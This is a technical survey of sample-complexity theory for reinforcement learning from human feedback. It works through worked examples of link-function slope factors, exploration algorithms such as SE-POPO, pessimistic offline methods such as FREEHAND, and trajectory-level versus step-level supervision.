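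In a multi-step process, the judge compares total rewards. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to this case by replacing the features of a response with the sum of the features along a trajectory. The bound has the same form, but the largest possible difference is now H times as large. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, totals can differ by up to H, and κ is 2 + e^H + e^(−H). At H = 20, κ is about 485 million and κ² is about 2.4 × 10¹⁷. (The printed multi-step bound omits the growing exponential from the formula for the smallest slope. This would make the slope at least 1/3, but the logistic function's slope never exceeds 1/4.) The number of comparisons in Wang and colleagues' theorem also contains κ², with the slope taken over all differences from −H to H. Judging single steps instead of whole trajectories would keep the largest difference at 1.

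### Does the bound need κ squared?

One of the two factors of κ comes from a loose step in the derivation. Step 3 used 1/4 for the variance of every answer, but the variance is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which equals the link function's slope, σ′(u), so answers are nearly free of noise where the link function is flat. If every comparison has the same reward difference u, the variance of the estimated difference is about 1/(nσ′(u)) for large n, which is κ/n when u is the largest difference. The bound above suggests κ²/n, which is larger by a factor of κ, or about 22,000 when u = 10.

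Researchers have used this fact in logistic bandits, where the learner picks one action and receives a reward of 0 or 1 with logistic probability. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) traces the progress from a regret bound of κd√T in 2010 to analyses that account for the variance. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) describes a later algorithm with regret of order d√T + κd² after T rounds. Here κ no longer multiplies √T, but with d = 10 and κ = 22,000, the κd² term is still the larger one until T reaches about 49 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

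A flat link function can even reduce regret in logistic bandits. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (Boudart, 2025) describes an improvement from d√T to d√(T/κ⋆), where κ⋆ is a related constant that can also be exponentially large. But these results measure regret in the probability of success. A fall in that probability from 0.9997 to 0.9975 adds only 0.0022 to the regret, although it corresponds to a reward difference of 2. RLHF theorems usually measure the loss in reward, so they do not get this benefit.

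For preferences over trajectories, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a regret bound with an extra factor of √κ. The number of rounds needed for an ε-optimal policy grows with the square of the regret coefficient, so it scales linearly with κ. Chen, Zhong and colleagues avoided κ in 2022 by assuming a linear preference model, whose link function has no flat part.

### An unknown or flat link function

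All these bounds assume that the learner knows the link function and that its slope stays above some positive number. Wang and colleagues show in two lemmas that the learner may be unable to identify the best policy without these assumptions.

One lemma shows that a learner that doesn't know the link function may be unable to identify the better policy from any number of comparisons, even if only two link functions are possible. Take the parcel-fetching robot without its option to search the storeroom. The remaining trajectories earn 0, 0.6 or 1. With a logistic link function, the storeroom run beats a failed run with probability 0.646, a successful desk run beats the storeroom run with probability 0.599, and a successful desk run beats a failed run with probability 0.731. Now suppose the storeroom run actually earns 0.9, and the link function is another increasing curve with values 0.599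 at 0.1, 0.646 at 0.9 and 0.731 at 1. The judge's answers have the same probabilities as before, so the learner can't use them to distinguish the two cases. Turning right has value 0.8 in both cases, so it is the better choice if the storeroom run earns 0.6 and the worse choice if it earns 0.9.

The other lemma concerns a link function whose slope has no positive lower bound. It covers the judge from the first section who always picks the better trajectory and so reveals only the order of the rewards.

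Both lemmas matter when the learner has to weigh one random outcome against another. If transitions are deterministic and the policy can choose any trajectory, knowing how the trajectories rank by reward is enough to identify the best one.

### Must exploration cost exponentially many comparisons?

A learner that chooses its own comparisons might be able to avoid uninformative ones, but the standard analysis does not use this. It bounds an optimistic learner's regret by the errors in its estimated rewards. The comparisons control only the errors in predicted win probabilities, so the analysis converts these into reward errors by dividing by the slope of the win probability as a function of the reward difference. This increases the bound by a factor of up to about e^(R_max), where R_max is the width of the reward range.

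Chen and colleagues argue that this is a weakness of the algorithms as well as the proofs. Many algorithms draw one response from the current policy and the other from the original reference policy. Suppose the reference response has reward 0, the current policy's response has reward 6, and an untested response has reward 8. The current response beats the reference response 99.75 per cent of the time, and the untested one beats it 99.97 per cent of the time. Telling these rates apart by two standard errors takes about 4,900 comparisons. The untested response beats the current one 88 per cent of the time, so seven direct comparisons between them are enough by the same standard.

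An experiment by Chen and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained a language model with DPO in repeated rounds, drawing the second response in each pair from either the latest policy or the initial one. After two rounds, both versions beat the initial model about 87 per cent of the time, but the version that used the latest policy had a higher average reward (−3.35 versus −4.09).

The exponential factor may be avoidable when responses of intermediate quality exist, although Xie and colleagues, who introduced the exploration method XPO in 2024, conjectured that it might be unavoidable. If two responses differ in reward by 10, estimating that difference from n direct comparisons gives a variance of about 22,000/n. Suppose nine other responses lie between them, spaced one unit apart. If the learner divides the n comparisons equally among the ten neighbouring pairs, each pair's estimated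 difference has variance 5.1/(n/10), and the sum of the ten has variance of about 509/n, which is 43 times smaller. With steps of one unit, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the reward range instead of exponentially.

### How SE-POPO avoids the exponential factor

The SE-POPO algorithm (Chen et al., 2025) also works up through intermediate responses, but it has to find them itself. It runs in about R_max stages. Within each stage, a fixed policy called the sampler supplies the second response in every comparison. In the first stage, the sampler is the reference policy. Each stage works as follows.

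1. The learner draws a prompt, one response from its current policy and one from the sampler, and asks the judge which is better.
2. It chooses a new policy by maximising the fit to all the comparisons in the stage plus a bonus. The bonus is the rate at which, according to the fitted preferences, the new policy would beat the sampler.
3. After T rounds, it picks one of the stage's policies at random, and this policy becomes the next sampler. The policy from the last stage is the output.

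The bonus is a form of optimism that favors a high predicted win rate, whereas earlier methods favor a high predicted reward. This makes it possible to bound the learner's shortfall in win rate without dividing by the slope. After T rounds, the average shortfall against the best policy is of order √(d log(|R|/δ)/T), up to another logarithm and a term for the KL penalty.

If the sampler is weak, a policy with nearly the best possible win rate against it may be far from the best reward, but it must be noticeably better than the sampler. If the best response beats the sampler's response almost every time, a policy that comes close to this win rate wins far more than half its comparisons with the sampler, and so improves on it by at least a constant amount. With R_max = 10, successive samplers come within 10, 9, 8 and so on of the best reward, except with small probability.

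Once the sampler is good, a lemma converts win rates back into rewards. Let y⋆ be the best response to a prompt, y the learner's response and y′ the sampler's. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

r(y⋆) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max [P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

Since y is at most 1 better than y′, it wins less than 75 per cent of the time. The proof then considers two cases. If y⋆ wins at least 80 per cent of the time, or y wins less than 45 per cent, the bracket is at least 0.05, so the right-hand side is at least R_max, and no response can fall short by more than that. Otherwise, both reward differences lie between −0.5 and 1.5, where the logistic function is steep enough to give the bound directly.

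The final guarantee is an ε-optimal policy after

Õ(d R_max⁷ log(|R|/δ)/ε²)

comparisons. The lemma contributes one factor of R_max to the error. Failures add up over R_max stages, which contributes another, and each failure can cost up to R_max in reward, which contributes a third. Setting an error proportional to R_max³/√T equal to ε makes T proportional to R_max⁶/ε², and there are about R_max stages of T rounds each.

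The factor R_max⁷ is still large. For a range of 5, R_max⁷ is 78,125, while κ² is about 22,600. For a range of 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million, while κ² is 485 million. Ignoring constants, the new bound improves on a bound with κ² only when the range exceeds about 6.6.

The main proof assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is a linear function of d features of the pair. With 100 responses to one prompt, a separate feature for each ordered pair gives d = 10,000, regardless of the reward range. If the reward is linear in 10 features, the preference probability is a logistic function of them, and expressing it linearly may take many more than 10 features. Chen and colleagues extend the theorem by replacing d with a general measure of complexity, but they do not bound that measure for linear rewards with a logistic link function, so the proof does not rule out that part of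 the exponential factor reappears in it.

The SE-POPO experiments provide little evidence about the exponential factor, because they did not vary the reward range. They also did not follow the procedure in the theorem, since the runs lasted three rounds and replaced the sampler in every round. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3 per cent, compared with 73.0 for XPO and 72.4 for repeated DPO.

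Later work still optimises win rates and has not settled the question. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) add a larger bonus for responses whose feature differences are poorly covered by past comparisons. The theoretical size of this bonus still contains the inverse of the smallest slope, which grows like e^S when rewards can differ by up to S. In practice, they replace it with a value set from the data. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, from September 2026, describes worst-case slopes as a common source of poor dependence on the reward scale. It also cites an algorithm for linear contextual dueling bandits whose leading regret term does not contain the worst-case slope.

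### Random transitions bring the exponential factor back

The proof for SE-POPO covers a contextual bandit, and Chen and colleagues leave the token-level process and multi-turn conversations to future work. The theorem applies to ordinary text generation if we treat a whole response as one action. But the lemma above relies on a policy that always produces the best response, and such a policy may not exist when transitions are random.

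Suppose a safe route always earns m and a gamble earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, so the safe route is better if m is above 5. A safe run beats a run that earned 0 with probability 0.9926 if m is 4.9 and 0.9939 if m is 5.1. Comparing a safe run with a run that earned 10 is equally uninformative, and comparing the gamble's two outcomes with each other gives no information about m. Separating the two values of m by two standard errors takes about 15,000 comparisons. If the gamble instead earns 0 or 20 and m is either 9.9 or 10.1, it takes about 2.2 million.

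The learner needs to know the size of a large reward difference, whereas in the bandit it only had to find the best response. As the rewards grow, the judge's answers approach those of a judge who always picks the better trajectory. There are no other trajectories here to use as intermediate steps, so the number of comparisons needed grows roughly as e^(R_max/2), however the learner chooses them.

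## What can be guaranteed from a fixed set of comparisons?

An offline learner receives N comparisons and has to choose a policy without asking for more, whereas SE-POPO can ask the judge about any response it has started to favour. The greedy policy is the one with the highest value under a reward fitted to the N comparisons by maximum likelihood. Zhu and colleagues prove that this policy can stay bad however many comparisons the dataset contains, even while the error of the reward estimate, measured on the compared pairs, goes to zero.

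### How the greedy policy fails

Their example has a single prompt and four actions. The true reward has coefficient −1 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second. (A third feature is zero for every action.)

| Action | Features | True reward | Estimated reward if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

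The judge makes n comparisons, n − 1 between A and B and one between B and C. D never appears, but it differs from C in the same way that A differs from B, so the many comparisons of A with B also show how much better D is than C.

B is worse than C by 1, yet it wins their only comparison with probability σ(−1), about 0.27. If it does, the likelihood keeps rising as the first coefficient grows, and the estimate stops only at the limit that Zhu and colleagues place on the length of the coefficient vector. For large n, that puts the first coefficient at about 1.36 when the truth is −1. The greedy policy then chooses A, which is 1.0 worse than D. More comparisons of A with B do nothing to correct this, so the expected shortfall stays near 0.27. (The theorem states a more cautious lower bound of 0.1.)

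The reward estimate still converges in the sense of the earlier bound, because only one compared pair in n involves the first feature. An error of 2.36 in its coefficient therefore adds only 2.36/√n to the root-mean-square error, or 0.024 at n = 10,000. But the greedy policy chooses the action with the highest estimate from all actions, including those that barely affect this error. Zhu and colleagues connect this to reward overoptimisation, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2022, where the true reward rises and then falls as training on a learned reward continues.

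### Penalising what the data leave uncertain

Zhu and colleagues keep the same estimate θ̂ but change how the learner uses it. They take all coefficient vectors within a distance f of θ̂, where f is the high-probability error bound, and score each policy by its value under the worst of them. For a linear reward the score has a closed form:

score(π) = (φ_π − v)·θ̂ − f √((φ_π − v)ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ (φ_π − v)).

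Here φ_π is the average feature vector of the responses π chooses, and v is a fixed reference vector. The second term is a penalty that is larger when the data contain less information about π.

In the example, suppose v = 0 and f = 10/√n. The square root is about √n for A and B, about 1 for D and exactly 0 for C. The penalty on A and B is therefore about 10 at any n, while the penalty on D is 10/√n. The learner chooses C, with a shortfall of 0.1, until n passes 10,000, when D's score becomes positive and the learner chooses D. Zhu and colleagues simulated the example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. The greedy policy did not become good as the data grew, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrank.

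With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall of the pessimistic policy is at most a constant times

κ √((d + log(1/δ))/n) · Λ, where Λ = √((φ_⋆ − v)ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ (φ_⋆ − v))

and φ_⋆ is the average feature vector of the best policy. (This form assumes that Σ_D has an inverse.) Bad policies may be as poorly covered as you like, since only the best policy enters Λ. In the example Λ is about 1.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order Λ√(d/n) on every problem with coverage Λ. Their hard problems have d/3 prompts with three actions each, and one of the two promising actions appears in only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons, or 2 per cent for Λ = 10. Each prompt then has about 6n/(dΛ²) comparisons that help decide between the two, which is too few to detect a reward difference much smaller than Λ√(d/n). They describe their method as optimal up to constants, but the lower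 bound lacks the κ in their upper bound, so the bounds match only if the reward range is fixed.

The choice of v matters because comparisons give information only about differences between actions. In the earlier example of two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the penalty on either action can be arbitrarily large if v = 0. Setting v = (1, 0) cancels the shared feature and keeps Λ at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the feature vector that occurs most often in the data.

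If the reward is a neural network, its features change during training and the closed form no longer applies. Zhu and colleagues see their theorem as a rationale for the penalty that InstructGPT's developers used to keep the trained policy near the original one. That penalty also discourages responses unlike those in the data, but it takes a different form and the theorem does not cover it.

### FREEHAND

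Zhan and colleagues extend pessimism to any class R of reward functions, including rewards that depend on the whole trajectory. They first present their algorithm, FREEHAND, for the case where the transition probabilities are known. In each comparison, one trajectory comes from a distribution μ_0 and the other from μ_1. V(π; r) denotes the value of policy π under reward r.

1. Find the reward r̂ in R that makes the judge's answers most likely.
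2. Keep every reward in R whose log-likelihood is within ζ of r̂'s.
3. Choose a reference distribution μ_ref over trajectories. Output the policy that maximises the minimum, over the kept rewards, of V(π; r) minus the average of r under μ_ref.

The third step gives each policy its worst-case lead over the reference.

The allowance ζ must be large enough that the second step keeps the true reward. For a finite class, ζ = log(|R|/δ) is enough. A candidate's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the judge's answers. The ratio of this likelihood to the true reward's has mean 1, so it exceeds |R|/δ with probability at most δ/|R|. Summed over all candidates, the probability that any of them exceeds the true reward's likelihood by that factor is at most δ. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the learner keeps every reward whose likelihood is at least one twenty-millionth of the best. For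 infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues apply the same argument to brackets and replace |R| with the bracketing number.

### Why the policy needs a reference

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the data contain many comparisons of trajectory X with trajectory Y. The comparisons show that X's reward is 0.5 higher than Y's, but not whether the rewards are 0.5 and 0 or 1 and 0.5. Suppose the true rewards are 1 and 0.5. A third trajectory, Z, never appears in the data, but every reward function in the class gives it a reward of 0.6.

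Without a reference, X has a worst-case reward of 0.5 and Z has 0.6, so the learner picks Z and falls 0.4 short. More comparisons would not help. With Y as the reference, the learner subtracts Y's reward before comparing worst cases. X leads Y by 0.5 under every kept reward, while Z's lead can be as small as 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the learner picks X.

Zhan and colleagues recommend μ_1 (or μ_0) as the reference, which also gives a guarantee relative to the policy behind the reference data. That policy has a lead of zero under every reward, so FREEHAND's output has a worst-case lead of at least zero. If the true reward is among those kept, the output is therefore at least as good as the reference policy, whatever the number of comparisons. For the parcel-fetching robot, the policy that flips a coin for both choices has value 0.475, so FREEHAND would return a policy with value at least 0.475 even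 from ten comparisons. The guarantee assumes that the learner knows the exact average of each candidate reward under the reference. Using a sample average instead adds an error of order √(log(1/δ)/N).

### The bound and its factors

The proof of the main bound is short. Let G(π, r) be the expected reward of π minus that of the reference, both under reward function r. Let π̂ be the policy FREEHAND returns, and let π_tar be any policy that π̂ is meant to match.

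- The shortfall of π̂ against π_tar is G(π_tar, r⋆) − G(π̂, r⋆), since the reference cancels.
- Replacing G(π̂, r⋆) with the worst case of G(π̂, r) can only increase this, because r⋆ is one of the kept rewards.
- Replacing the worst case for π̂ with the worst case for π_tar can only increase it again, because π̂ has the best worst case of all policies.

The remaining error comes from using a single kept reward to estimate how much π_tar outperforms the reference. The terms involving π̂ cancel, so the data don't have to cover π̂. With a greedy policy there is no such cancellation, and the error in estimating that policy's value stays in the bound.

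To relate this error to the data, Zhan and colleagues define a coefficient C. For each reward in the class, take its average error in the reward difference between a target trajectory and a reference trajectory, and divide by its root-mean-square error over the compared pairs. C is the largest such ratio, or zero if none is positive. With probability at least 1 − δ, the output is within ε of the target after about

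N = C² κ² log(𝒩/δ) / ε²

comparisons, where 𝒩 is the bracketing number of R, or |R| if the class is finite. The theorem requires realizability and rewards between 0 and some r_max.

For the robot, with the coin-flipping policy as both data source and reference, C² is at most the trajectory concentrability C_tr = 4. Rewards span a range of 1, so κ² is about 26. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 16.8. At ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 174,000 comparisons, ignoring the constant. Squaring the number of candidates would less than double this figure, because the logarithm grows slowly. Widening the reward range to 5 would multiply it by almost 900.

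The bound C² ≤ C_tr holds for every class when the reference is μ_1, with C_tr measured against μ_0. It is tight for a class that contains all functions of the trajectory, but C can be far smaller. In the earlier 20-step example, where the data choose between two actions by coin flip at every step, C_tr is about a million. If the reward is a sum of 20 unknown terms, one for the action at each step, a direct calculation gives C² = 10. (Whether some dependence on C_tr is unavoidable is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

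In the linear case, the theorem recovers the result of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. Its κ can also be smaller because it depends on the actual range of the rewards instead of the product of the bounds on the feature and coefficient norms.

The third step of FREEHAND finds the policy by solving a maximum over policies of a minimum over rewards, which Zhan and colleagues say is computationally hard in general. They propose replacing the strict cut-off at ζ with a penalty on rewards that fit the data badly, then updating policy and reward by gradient steps in opposite directions. They do not test this version, and the theorem does not apply to it.

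### Unknown transitions

When the transition probabilities are unknown, a second version of FREEHAND estimates them from the same trajectories. For each step h, it fits a model of the next state by maximum likelihood and keeps every model whose likelihood is close to the maximum. It then minimises over the kept rewards and models together.

Suppose the robot already knew the rewards and only had to learn how often a right turn leads to the front desk. If 80 of 100 right turns succeed, a lower limit two standard errors below the observed success rate is 0.72, so turning right still beats the storeroom's 0.6. If 8 of 10 succeed, the lower limit is about 0.55, and a pessimistic learner turns left.

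The guarantee gains a second term, so the shortfall is at most of order

C κ √(log(𝒩/δ)/N) + H r_max C_P √(log(H𝒩_P/δ)/N),

where 𝒩_P is the largest bracketing number of the transition classes. The coefficient C_P compares the error of the transition models on the states and actions of the target with their error on the data. Only single steps matter here, even if the reward depends on the entire trajectory, and C_P² is at most the state-action concentrability against the pooled data. The factor H r_max comes from replacing the true transitions with the estimated ones a step at a time. Each replacement changes the expected reward by at most r_max times the error at that step, and there are about H replacements.

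Either term can dominate. With 10 steps and a total reward of at most 1, κ² is about 26 and (H r_max)² is 100. If each step can earn 1, then r_max = 10, κ² is 485 million and (H r_max)² is 10,000. The second term has no κ because the learner sees transitions directly instead of through the judge's answers. For the same reason, extra trajectories without judgements would reduce the second term.

The guarantee of doing at least as well as the reference data weakens, though. The second term remains even when C = 0, because a wrong transition model can make the reference policy look worse than its own data.

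### Comparisons of single actions

So far the judge has compared whole trajectories, but the judge can instead compare two actions in a given state. Zhu et al. and Zhan et al. both assume that the judge's choice depends on Q⋆(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. At the robot's starting point, Q⋆ is 0.8 for turning right and 0.6 for turning left, so the judge prefers right with probability σ(0.2), about 55 per cent.

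For two actions in the same state, the difference in Q⋆ equals the difference in the advantage function, A⋆(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s), where V⋆(s) is the best value achievable from s. The advantage measures how much a single wrong action reduces the achievable value, which may be small even in a long task. If no single wrong action reduces it by more than 1, comparing actions instead of trajectories lowers κ for the earlier 20-step task from about 485 million to about 5.

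But answering according to Q⋆ requires much more of the judge, who would need to know the transition probabilities and the best way to continue after either action. A judge who assumes that the robot will go on to search at the front desk, where searching earns nothing, would prefer turning left.

Pessimism is also difficult in this setting. A pessimistic learner needs a lower bound on the value of each policy it considers, and Zhu and colleagues point out that these comparisons give bounds only on Q⋆, the value of acting optimally after the current choice. They therefore expect the greedy policy to perform well only when the data cover all feature directions.

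Zhan and colleagues also use a greedy policy, but they weaken the coverage requirement by adding a margin condition. Their method fits the advantage function separately at each step and takes the action with the highest estimate. The data must cover all actions in the states that the best policy visits. The margin condition limits how often an action is almost as good as the best one. For states visited by the best policy, the probability that a given action is worse than the best one by more than 0 but less than α must be at most (α/α_0)^β, for constants α_0 and β.

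A larger β means fewer near-ties between actions. The number of comparisons per step grows as ε^(−(β+2)/β), which is 1/ε³ for β = 1, 1/ε² for β = 2 and 1/ε when β is infinite. At ε = 0.01, these are 1,000,000, 10,000 and 100, before multiplying by the other factors. The robot satisfies the condition with infinite β because the smallest gap on the best policy's route is 0.2, between turning right and turning left.

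The shortfall bound is also proportional to H and to the number of actions, which would be large for a language model choosing among tens of thousands of tokens. (The proof carries a further factor of r_max that the printed theorem omits.)

The margin condition does not apply to exact ties, so the guarantee can fail when they occur. Suppose two first actions are equally good, but the data cover only what happens after one of them. The greedy policy may choose the other and reach states where the data don't show which action is best. The guarantee holds if the best action is unique wherever the choice affects later states, or if the data also cover the states that follow a tied action.

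### Visible rewards and a limited set of prompts

In the contextual bandit theorem of Zhu and colleagues, the learner can average over the true distribution of prompts when it chooses a policy. Developers train on a finite set of prompts, which can introduce another error. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, isolate this error by giving the learner the true reward of every response instead of comparisons. Here n is the number of training prompts. They assume a linear reward and the KL-regularised objective, and consider policies that multiply the reference policy's probabilities by an exponential of a linear score.

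The analysis relies mainly on algorithmic stability, which measures the largest change in the objective at any prompt when one of the n training prompts is replaced. If this change is small, the policy cannot have closely fitted individual training prompts, so its results on them reliably indicate its results on new ones. The total shortfall also includes the random variation of the best value across training sets and any error from incomplete optimisation.

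One theorem covers the case where the responses to the prompts vary in every feature direction, with a variance of at least σ on average. Given enough prompts, training then identifies the true coefficients exactly, with high probability. This is possible because the true coefficients maximise the objective on every prompt separately, so a finite set of prompts adds no noise and can only leave some coefficients undetermined. With 10 features and feature and coefficient vectors of length at most 1, σ cannot exceed 0.1, and even at that value the theorem requires about 1.5 million prompts at δ = 0.05.

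Li and colleagues consider such full coverage unrealistic. They instead make the weaker assumption that the part of any feature vector outside the directions covered by the prompts shrinks as n grows. The shortfall of the best policy on the training prompts is then of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithms. Using T steps of gradient ascent adds a term of order T^(−1/4), while stochastic gradient ascent adds one of order T^(−1/8). Ignoring constants, reducing the added term to 0.1 takes 10,000 steps of gradient ascent or 100 million steps of stochastic gradient ascent.

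They criticise earlier work for requiring strict coverage to recover the reward parameters. The objection is fair for analyses that need every coefficient, but the pessimistic bounds above require only that the data cover the target policy. The two kinds of result also concern different errors. If a developer replaces the true reward with one fitted to comparisons, the stability theorem can still describe how well the policy maximises that fitted reward on new prompts. It does not cover errors in the fitted reward itself, such as ranking A above D in the four-action example.

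## Does one label per trajectory cost more than one label per step?

In a bandit, an episode consists of one action, so a label for the episode is also a label for the action. This is no longer true when an episode has H steps. Most of the theory of offline reinforcement learning assumes that the learner sees the reward of every step, but a judge who compares two trajectories gives only one bit about two sums of H rewards. Work from 2023 suggested that the amount of data needed could therefore grow exponentially with H. Results from 2025 and 2026 reduce this to polynomial growth, but only if the data and the reward satisfy certain conditions.

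### The lower bounds from 2023

The squared coefficient in FREEHAND's guarantee can reach C_tr, which is about a million in the earlier example of 20 coin flips, where C_sa is 2. Zhan and colleagues prove two lower bounds that seem to rule out replacing C_tr with C_sa. In both, the first trajectory of each pair comes from μ_0 and the second from μ_1, and only μ_0 has to cover the target.

For any C above 1 and any horizon of at least 2, there is a choice of μ_1 for which every algorithm has an expected shortfall of order min(C − 1, 1) on at least one problem with C_sa at most C. This bound does not depend on the number of comparisons N, so collecting more comparisons does not lower it. It holds even if the reward is a sum of per-step rewards.

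The other bound applies to problems with C_tr at most C. For large N, the shortfall is at least of order √((C − 1)/N), which matches FREEHAND's dependence on C_tr and N. But the bound also holds for H = 1, where C_tr and C_sa are the same, and for longer problems in which only one step matters. It therefore does not show that a long horizon makes learning harder when C_sa is small, so the argument against C_sa depends on the first bound.

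### Why errors cannot hide in the sum

Suppose a learner fits a reward function to trajectory totals. Let f(s, a) be the function's error at one step and f(τ) the sum of these errors along a trajectory. The labels give information only about f(τ), so the learner cannot detect a constant moved from one step's rewards to another's. Such a shift is harmless because it leaves every policy's value unchanged. Errors cause problems when they cancel on the trajectories in the data but not on the target policy's trajectories.

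Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that such errors must be small if a single Markov policy generated the data and C_sa is small. Write E_π for an average over the target's trajectories and E_μ for an average over the data. Their change-of-trajectory-measure lemma is

E_π[f(τ)²] ≤ constant × H³ C_sa E_μ[f(τ)²].

The proof has four steps.

1. Under a Markov policy, what happened before a state and what happens after it are independent, given the state. Suppose f(τ) is nearly always close to zero in the data. In any state the data visit often, the error accumulated so far must then be close to some fixed value b, and the error still to come must be close to −b. If either varied much, the two parts would often fail to cancel.
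2. When the data often contain a move from one state to the next, the error at that step must be close to the change in b between the two states.
3. Moves that violate this are rare in the data. The target makes them at most C_sa times as often, because the next state depends only on the current state and action.
4. On all other trajectories, the changes in b add up to zero, since b is zero at the start and at the end. What remains is at most a small tolerance for each step.

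A rare move can occur at any of H steps, which contributes one factor of H. The tolerances also add up over H steps, and squaring their sum contributes H². The constant in the full proof is 7,425, so for the coin-flip data this bound is smaller than C_tr only when H is at least 29.

A policy's value depends on the average of f(τ), and for that average a smaller factor is enough. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, prove a bound that implies

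(E_π[f(τ)])² ≤ H C_sa E_μ[f(τ)²].

One can derive this by reweighting the data. The usual weight for a trajectory is d(τ)/μ(τ), and its mean square can be as large as C_tr. Since f(τ) is a sum over steps, however, other weights also work. It is enough that, among data trajectories passing through a given state and action at step h, the average weight equals w_h = d_h(s_h, a_h)/μ_h(s_h, a_h). The additive weight

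W = w_1 + Σ_(h≥2) (w_h − ρ_h)

has this property, where ρ_h is the same ratio for the state s_h alone. Given s_h, the terms from earlier steps have average ρ_h, which the −ρ_h removes, and the terms from later steps have average zero. The terms are also uncorrelated, so the mean square of W is at most 1 + H(C_sa − 1), which is no more than H C_sa. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives the bound.

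With 20 coin flips, the usual weight is 1,048,576 for the one trajectory that matches the target at every step and zero for all others. The additive weight is 1 plus the number of matching actions minus the number of mismatches. Its mean square is 21, because partly matching trajectories also contribute.

### Why the two sets of results disagree

Jia and colleagues draw both trajectories of a pair from one policy that covers the target, whereas Zhan and colleagues let μ_1 be a distribution that covers the target badly. This difference does not cause the conflict.

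Because the two trajectories in a pair are independent, the mean squared error in their reward difference is the variance of f(τ) under μ_0, plus its variance under μ_1, plus the squared difference between the two averages. If this total is small, f(τ) must be nearly constant on trajectories from μ_0, with a value close to its average under μ_1. After that average is subtracted from f in equal parts at each step, the bound of Yuan and colleagues implies that f(τ) has nearly the same average under the target policy. The reward estimate therefore gives nearly the correct difference in average reward between the target policy and μ_1, even if μ_1 does not cover the target policy at all.

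In FREEHAND's terms, the squared coefficient is at most H C_sa if a Markov policy generated μ_0 and every candidate reward is a sum over steps. With known transitions and μ_1 as the reference, about

N = H C_sa κ² log(𝒩/δ)/ε²

comparisons are then enough. For the 20 coin flips, with total rewards between 0 and 1, a million candidate rewards, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1.7 million. Using C_tr in the same formula gives 46 billion.

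The conflict arises instead because the theorem of Zhan and colleagues allows data that no single Markov policy could have generated. Suppose a task has two steps, each with actions A and B, and the state does not record the first action. Half of the trajectories come from an operator who always chooses A and half from one who always chooses B. Consider two possible reward functions.

| Trajectory | In the data? | Total if A is right first, then B | Total if B is right first, then A |
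|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | Half the time | 1 | 1 |
| B, B | Half the time | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | Never | 2 | 0 |
| B, A | Never | 0 | 2 |

The best policy is A then B in one case and B then A in the other. In both cases, its action at each step appears in half the data, so C_sa is 2. But the judge's answers are also the same in both cases, so any policy falls at least 1 short of the best policy in one of them, however many comparisons are collected. If the number of states and actions is fixed, only correlations of this kind can keep the shortfall from shrinking, because the formula above covers Markov data and the second version of FREEHAND learns unknown transitions.

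Each operator follows a Markov policy, but the mixture of the two does not behave like one. A dataset that pools trajectories from several versions of a robot's policy can have the same problem. The guarantee still holds if one of the pooled policies covers the target by itself, but the bound is multiplied by one divided by that policy's share of the data. If the policy supplied a quarter of the trajectories, the bound is four times as large.

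Adding the history to the state makes any data Markov but does not solve the problem. In the example, the second state would then record the first action, and the data would never contain B after A, so C_sa would be infinite. States in the token-level process for text generation also record the history, so, as Jia and colleagues note, their lemma gives no improvement there.

### OPAC and the extra factor of H

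The remaining difference in sample complexity is a power of H. Ren and Xie (2026) first study it with scores instead of comparisons in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and each of n trajectories has one label between 0 and H whose expected value is the trajectory's total reward.

The simplest approach, from Jia and colleagues, uses least squares to fit a reward function to the trajectory totals in half of the data, fills in the step rewards in the other half, and runs any offline algorithm on the result. Because the reward function doesn't change after it is fitted, the data have to cover every policy the algorithm might return. Jia and colleagues also give a pessimistic method that needs coverage only of the best policy, but the amount of data it needs grows as H⁵ when the reward at each step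 can be as large as 1.

Ren and Xie's algorithm, OPAC, also needs coverage of only the best policy. It searches a class of reward functions and a class of value functions. A value function f estimates the reward still to come after each state and action. OPAC starts from a policy that acts uniformly at random, then repeats two operations.

1. It chooses the reward function and value function that make the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the actions in the data. A penalty applies if the rewards do not fit the trajectory labels. A second penalty applies if the value at one step differs from the reward plus the expected value at the next.
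2. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(f/η) and rescales. Actions with higher estimated values become more likely, and the constant η controls how fast.

After K rounds, OPAC returns a mixture that picks one of the K policies at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end.

The guarantee requires realizability and Bellman completeness, the assumption that applying one step of dynamic programming to any value function in the class gives another function in the class. The squared gap between f and its one-step target is positive even for a perfect f, because the target depends on the random next state. OPAC estimates this unavoidable part by fitting the best function in the class to the same targets, then subtracts it. Completeness is needed because the subtraction is wrong if the class does not contain the right function.

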